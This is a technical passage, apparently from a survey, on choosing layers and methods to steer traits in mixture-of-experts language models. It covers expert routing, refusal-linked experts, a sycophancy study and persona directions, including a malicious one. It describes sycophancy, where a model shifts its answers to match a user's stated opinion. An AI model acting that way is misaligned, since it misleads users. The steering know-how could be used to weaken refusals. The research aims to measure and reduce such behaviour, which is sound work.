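Two other groups used the depth pattern to decide what to train. Deng and colleagues first confirmed that the U-shape also appears when models work on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They then trained models in each target language while pushing their middle-layer routing towards the routing that had produced correct answers in English. They applied this push only on questions that the model got right in English and wrong in the target language. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.0% in OLMoE and from 52.1% to 54.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE. These gains are larger than those from steering, and suggest that middle-layer routing is a useful training target. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning can't show whether it is a better target than routing in other layers.

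Zheng and colleagues trained only selected experts, choosing language-specific ones in the early and late layers and widely shared ones in the middle. On a Bengali question-answering test, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 51.5 to 54.2, but training the same number of randomly chosen experts raised it almost as much, to 53.5. In Phi-3.5-MoE, choosing experts by depth led to a score of 46.9, lower than the 49.5 from the simpler rule of training the most-used experts.

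### From languages to behavioural traits

The steering results support intervening in the middle layers to transfer a skill from one language to another, because languages share experts there. An expert that helps with mathematics in English can also help in Swahili. Near the ends, the same steering makes the model treat Swahili more like English in the layers where it needs to read or write Swahili. The losses there show only that making languages more alike in those layers is harmful, so other interventions in them may still work.

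These experiments tried to make one language's routing resemble another's, which is a different goal from making a model refuse more often or answer more honestly. None of them measured refusals, honesty or faithfulness to a document. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model's disposition has changed either, since a model can become better at mathematics without becoming any more or less willing to help with a harmful request.

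One result points the other way. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, blocking a language's own experts in the late layers drastically changed the language of the model's answers, while blocking those in the middle layers hardly changed it. Output language is a trait under the earlier definition because it can vary while the request and the model's knowledge stay the same. It may be a special case because it is closely tied to vocabulary, but other traits also depend partly on which words a model produces, including a refusal that opens with a stock phrase.

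The "middle" in these studies is also usually much wider than the middle third. Bandarkar and colleagues steered a range covering 58% of the layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 67% in GPT-OSS-20B, and Chen and colleagues steered a range covering 63%. The range is about a third only in Phi-3.5-MoE, where it starts a quarter of the way through the layers and ends just past halfway. The results support avoiding the outermost layers more strongly than they support searching only the central ones.

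The sharing of experts between languages suggests a way to test where a trait such as refusal is controlled. If middle-layer experts support refusal in general, boosting the ones found with English prompts should also increase refusals in French or Chinese. The effect should be weaker in a language such as Bambara, whose routing differs from that of English throughout the model. Boosting late experts that only help to write English refusals should have little effect in any other language. Researchers could boost equal numbers of refusal-linked experts at each depth and count refusals in several languages. This would test whether refusal depends mainly on the middle layers, and whether that is because languages share experts there.

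## Choosing the layers and the kind of intervention

Comparing depths fairly requires making the same kind of change to the same number of experts in each block of layers. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) did this for topics and text formats in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its design would also suit behavioural traits.

For a topic such as religion, they ran a few typical words through the model and found the expert that most often ranked first at each layer. These experts formed a path through the model. While the model generated text, they added a constant to the router scores of the experts on the path. For comparison, they gave the same boost to one random expert per layer.

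The religion path was built from Chinese words and tested on English ones, so repeating the words behind the path couldn't raise the score. Steering layers 16–31 made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as the random path did. Steering eight layers at a time made the words 3.5 and 8.4 times as likely in the two middle windows and had no effect in the others. Since every window had the same width, the number of layers steered doesn't explain the difference.

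However, the religion words remained rare, as their probability rose only from about 0.1% to 0.8%. Steering towards money made money words 3.6 times as likely in the model's predictions but no more common in the text it wrote. Format steering changed the text as well. When Athmaram and colleagues moved a colon in Python code onto the path for colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, compared with 2% for a random path. Each digit makes another digit more likely, so digits still made up 60% of the output when only the first four tokens were steered. A sweep should therefore score written answers as well as probabilities.

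The religion result also depends on the model. The same steering made religion words 3.2 times as likely as the random path did in Qwen1.5-MoE, but only 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE and 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### A procedure for comparing layers

1. Define the behaviour so that a judge can score it in written answers. Choose a control task that needs similar skills but that the intervention should leave unchanged.
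2. Rank the experts on contrasting texts, keeping the counted words the same in both sets where possible.
3. Divide the model into blocks with the same number of layers. In each block, alter the same number of high-ranking experts in the same way.
4. Repeat the test with several random sets of experts from the same layers.
5. Measure the effect on the behaviour and the damage to everything else separately, at several strengths.
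6. Choose the block on one set of questions and confirm the result on another.

The random experts should resemble the selected ones, because experts that run often or have large outputs can change the text more, whatever their role. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also compared the religion path with experts that ran equally often and with experts whose outputs were equally large. The religion path made religion words 3.7 times as likely as the first group did and 6.6 times as likely as the second.

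Changing equal numbers of experts doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-ranked expert normally supplies about 42% of the mixture, but the boost raised the chosen expert's share to about 96%. When its share was close to the natural one, the religion expert still made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, while a random expert did not make them more likely. Deactivation has a similar problem, because five experts may carry most of the router weight in one layer and very little in another. Logging how much weight each edit moves shows whether edits to two blocks are comparable.

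### Reading a sweep: an invented example

Suppose a researcher wants a 48-layer model to follow supplied documents more closely. Each layer has 128 experts, and eight run for each token. The researcher divides the model into six blocks of eight layers and, one block at a time, deactivates the 40 experts in that block most strongly linked to answering from memory. For a baseline, the researcher deactivates ten random sets of 40 experts from the same block, matched to the targeted experts for how often they run, and averages the results.

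The main test has 1,000 questions about documents with altered facts, and the control has 1,000 ordinary reading questions. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Layers altered | Follows document, selected experts | Follows document, random experts | Control accuracy, selected experts | Coherent answers, selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | 94% | 98% |
| 0–7 | 51% | 50% | 70% | 72% |
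| 8–15 | 67% | 60% | 93% | 97% |
| 16–23 | 74% | 61% | 94% | 98% |
| 24–31 | 72% | 60% | 93% | 97% |
| 32–39 | 66% | 65% | 92% | 96% |
| 40–47 | 73% | 62% | 85% | 78% |

With 1,000 questions, a gap of less than about four points between two results could easily be chance, so these results don't show a difference between layers 16–23 and layers 24–31. Both beat random experts by at least twelve points with almost no damage. Layers 8–15 give a smaller but real gain, so the useful range starts before the middle third.

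In layers 0–7, changing random experts lowers the main score as much as changing the selected ones. This block is sensitive to any change of this size, so the result doesn't show which experts there matter for faithfulness.

In layers 32–39, the selected experts raise the score by six points, but random experts raise it by five. Without the random baseline, the researcher would have credited the gain to the ranking. Perhaps any disturbance in these layers weakens the model's recall, so it relies more on the document.

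Layers 40–47 beat their baseline by eleven points, but too many answers become incoherent. The researcher should try altering ten or twenty experts there before ruling the block out. If most of the gain remains and the answers are coherent again, the late block may be as good a target as the middle.

The last test, on new questions, compares 80 experts from layers 16–31 with the 80 highest-ranked experts from the whole model. If the experts from the whole model steer just as well, limiting the search to the middle layers saves time but doesn't improve the steering.

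### What to change

SteerMoE raises or lowers experts' router scores, but a researcher can also intervene elsewhere in the model.

| What changes | Typical method | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Raise or lower experts' scores | Needs only routing logs | Cannot select or remove shared experts, and removes everything else a blocked expert does |
| Expert outputs | Subtract a direction from what an expert returns | Can include shared experts | Requires finding a direction for each expert |
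| Residual stream | Add a direction to a layer's vector | Works wherever the behaviour comes from | Can change routing in that layer and later ones |
| Attention heads | Add a direction to the outputs of a few heads | Can target a narrow source of the behaviour | Misses behaviour that arises in the experts |
| Weights | Retrain routers or selected experts, or rewrite one | Adds no work when the model runs | Harder to adjust for each request |

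Changing the routing makes most sense if the behaviour depends on which experts run. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with compliant answers in three models. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request used more similar experts than two refusals of different requests did. Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure were also routed more similarly than random pairs, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.10 against about 0.23. Routing therefore followed the subject more closely than the behaviour. A small difference in routing can still matter, since SteerMoE changed some models' behaviour by altering only a few experts.

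Adding a direction to the residual stream avoids having to choose experts, but the router reads the same vector, so the edit can also change which experts run. Zhang and colleagues remove the part of the edit that the router can detect. If h is the token's vector, u the planned edit and W the router's matrix, they use

h′ = h + P u, with P chosen so that W h′ = W h

For example, if a router reads only the first two entries of a three-entry vector, an edit of (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) becomes (0, 0, 0.5). The router's scores stay the same, but the experts receive a different input. The edit can still affect later routers, so the method also corrects the vector at selected later layers, using a stored run of the unedited model.

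In six models, this raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%. A standard residual-stream method reached 42.2%. The two methods also calculate the direction differently, so this gap doesn't isolate the benefit of protecting the routing. A separate test on Mixtral gives more direct evidence of that benefit, because existing steering methods worked much better when the researchers kept the original routing.

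Editing facts worked less cleanly. After the edits, a model preferred the new fact in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but it still preferred the right answer to a neighbouring question in only 22.9%, down from 85.0%. The edits were therefore poorly targeted, despite the high score on the new facts.

### Sycophancy: the same components, different edits

*THESIS-MoE*, from August 2026, compares several kinds of edit for one behavioural trait, sycophancy, which it defines as the change in a model's answer caused by the user's stated opinion. Agreement alone doesn't count, because the model might have given the same answer if the user had stated no opinion.

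The researchers used 8,234 multiple-choice questions, each with and without an opinion. For each version, they subtracted the score of the answer that opposes the opinion from the score of the answer that agrees with it. The "belief push" is how much this difference increases when the opinion is added. If the agreeing answer trails by 0.5 without the opinion and leads by 1.5 with it, the belief push is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. An edit that reduces it to 0.6 removes 70% of the sycophancy.

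To locate the behaviour, they swapped internal activations between the two versions. A component passed if inserting its neutral activation into the opinion version reduced the push and inserting its opinion activation into the neutral version created one. Both effects also had to be stronger than in a control component of the same type.

| Model | Attention blocks | Expert blocks | Attention heads | Single experts |
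|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Granite | 6 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

All the selected blocks were in the upper half of the model. The push was close to zero in the early and middle layers and then rose sharply, so a search limited to the middle third would probably miss much of it. But the directions and edits concern only the token where the model chooses its answer. This could hide work that earlier layers do while the model reads the opinion, as with the tracing of factual recall.

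The researchers tested two ways of subtracting a direction d linked to the opinion from a component's output o. In these formulas, d̂ is the same direction scaled to length one, and c is the strength:

fixed: o′ = o − c ‖d‖ d̂

conditional: o′ = o − c (o · d̂) d̂

If the direction d is (2, 0) and c = 1, fixed subtraction changes an output of (3, 1) to (1, 1). It also changes (0, 1), which contains none of the direction, to (−2, 1). Conditional subtraction changes (3, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A third method trained small gates to control how much to edit each component.

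The table shows how much of the belief push each method removed. The figures in brackets are scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the routing | 39% (68%) | 23% (83%) | 41% (85%) |
| Fixed subtraction | 42% (72%) | 31% (65%) | 38% (75%) |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% (100%) | 87% (92%) | 60% (103%) |
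| Learned gates | 90% (115%) | 63% (111%) | 32% (115%) |

Changing the routing removed less than half of the push and harmed mathematics in every model. Asking the model to be objective increased the push by 8–29%. The researchers don't interpret GSM8K scores above 100% as better reasoning, because sampling and the choice of settings could explain them.

The conditional edits lowered MMLU exam scores more than fixed subtraction did. Conditional subtraction kept 80–86% of the original score and the gates kept 82–89%, while fixed subtraction kept 92–99%. The best method therefore depends partly on which control task is used.

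The researchers also applied both subtractions to nine sets of components, including attention blocks, attention heads, expert blocks and single experts. Fixed subtraction did the most damage when applied to single experts, where GSM8K accuracy collapsed almost immediately. The advantage of conditional subtraction grew as the targets became smaller, from blocks to heads to experts.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the search found no single routed expert linked to sycophancy, yet conditional subtraction removed more of the push than in the other two models. *THESIS-MoE* attributes this to the model's shared experts, which a comparison of routed experts can't detect. That limitation doesn't show whether the shared experts carry the behaviour, and attention may matter more, since eight of the nine blocks selected in this model are attention blocks. A researcher who checked only the routing could wrongly conclude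 that the model had no component to steer.

### Traits in attention heads and the residual stream

Work on dense models gives another reason to look beyond the experts. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas, such as humorous, sycophantic and malicious, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated a "persona direction" by subtracting a model's average internal vector under a neutral instruction from its average under an instruction to adopt the persona. Adding this direction while the model writes strengthens the persona.

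For most personas, most of the effect came from three attention heads in a single layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen, starting with these three, made the personas much weaker, while switching off random heads did not. Steering the output of the feed-forward step, which the experts perform in a mixture-of-experts model, had little effect in either Qwen or Llama.

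They also compared five places to add the persona direction, using the highest average persona score (out of 100) that each reached with coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the three heads reached 60.7, the whole attention output 28.9, and the residual stream after the feed-forward step 17.8. The heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. This score would also suit a layer sweep, because it compares places at an acceptable loss of coherence rather than at the same nominal strength.

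The same researchers found such heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the pattern was less regular. The most effective attention layer was 27, 32 or 39, depending on the persona, and only layer 27 is in the middle third. The test shows that attention can control personas in a mixture-of-experts model, but not how much the experts contribute.

Persona directions in the residual stream of dense models also tend to work best from the middle layers onwards. Earlier work searched every fourth layer and recommended layers 16 and 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers using sparse autoencoders on the same models have found features for traits such as sarcasm and cruelty between about a third and just over half of the way through the layers.

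Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, steered OLMo-3-7B, another dense model, at layer 16 or 20. Directions extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished chat model. This is good evidence that the directions are stable, but it isn't independent evidence about depth, because the researchers chose the layers based on the earlier findings.

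These results suggest that a middle-layer cluster of behaviour-linked experts could reflect something attention has already added to the residual stream. Running the same sweep on attention outputs and expert outputs would help check this. If editing attention works as well and does less damage, there is little reason to alter the experts.

### Altering several experts at once

A sweep usually changes more than one expert, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tested this in April 2026 by steering towards pairs of experts linked to types of words. The percentages show how much more likely those words became.

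| Pair | Each expert alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Time and places, both in layer 4 | +567% and +44% | +41% and +35% |
| Time in layer 4, numbers in layer 7 | +567% and +19% | +513% and +18% |

When both changes were made in the same layer, most of the effect on time words disappeared, but the two effects combined almost fully when the changes were made in different layers. The researchers attribute the loss to the steering method, which changes the score of every expert in the layer, rather than to overlap between the experts. Boosting router scores directly could cause a similar problem, since only a fixed number of experts in a layer can be active at once and their weights usually add up to a fixed total. Spreading changes over several layers is therefore a reasonable default.

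These results come from eight-layer models with 76–84 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text. Each expert could read only one direction and write only one, so it was far simpler than an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pairs also concerned vocabulary, so a researcher steering a trait in a large model would have to repeat the test.

### When to target the first or last layers

The last layers are the better target for controlling the language of an answer. Chen and colleagues caused Qwen3-30B-A3B to switch languages by blocking late experts, even when the model only had to reproduce a text in the same language. Consistent with this, Athmaram and colleagues couldn't steer language through the model's middle layers. Early layers are a sensible target if the model misreads its input, for example in a language it handles poorly.

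Output format may not be controlled by the same layers as language. In the clock-time experiment, steering the middle layers raised the probability of time-related tokens to 42%, compared with 8% for the early layers and 9% for the late ones. A local rule, such as closing a bracket, may still depend on late experts like the one in OLMoE's last layer, so the sweep should include the early and late layers for any behaviour that affects wording or layout.

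Late edits may also need repeating at every token. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports that when the deepest layers of six models were changed slightly, the effect on the next token was only 3–6% of the immediate effect. The result is tentative, because an AI model ran most of the experiments and Elie has no expertise in the area, but it is a reason to test whether late edits persist.

### Signs of a wrong choice

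Broken fluency is the most obvious sign, but standard benchmarks can miss it. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened personas in dense models, MMLU scores usually changed by less than half a point, even after the text had become incoherent. Perplexity didn't track the incoherence reliably either, and an instruction-following test detected it late, so a person or a separate model has to judge complete answers.

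The control task must also include the tokens that the intervention changes. In *THESIS-MoE*, the subtractions and gates act only when the model chooses an answer, so perplexity on ordinary text stays the same by design and can't show whether those edits would harm a long reply.

A drop in performance on the control task usually means that the edit is too strong or too broad. Related behaviours need a separate test, because an intervention can change the wrong behaviour without lowering general accuracy. When Athmaram and colleagues steered a model towards nature, words about nature became less likely and words about religion more likely.

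If blocking the selected experts has no more effect than blocking random ones, the ranking has not found a useful target in that block. In the small geometric-routing models, by contrast, blocking one expert reduced the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no measurable effect. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also did almost nothing, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Researchers should therefore check that an expert runs on the test prompts before concluding that it has no role.

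Finding no effect from removing one expert isn't enough to reject a layer. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that the model itself had selected for religious text and clock times, and found no reliable drop compared with removing a matched expert. The rest of the model may have compensated, so the next step is to remove the selected experts across the whole block.
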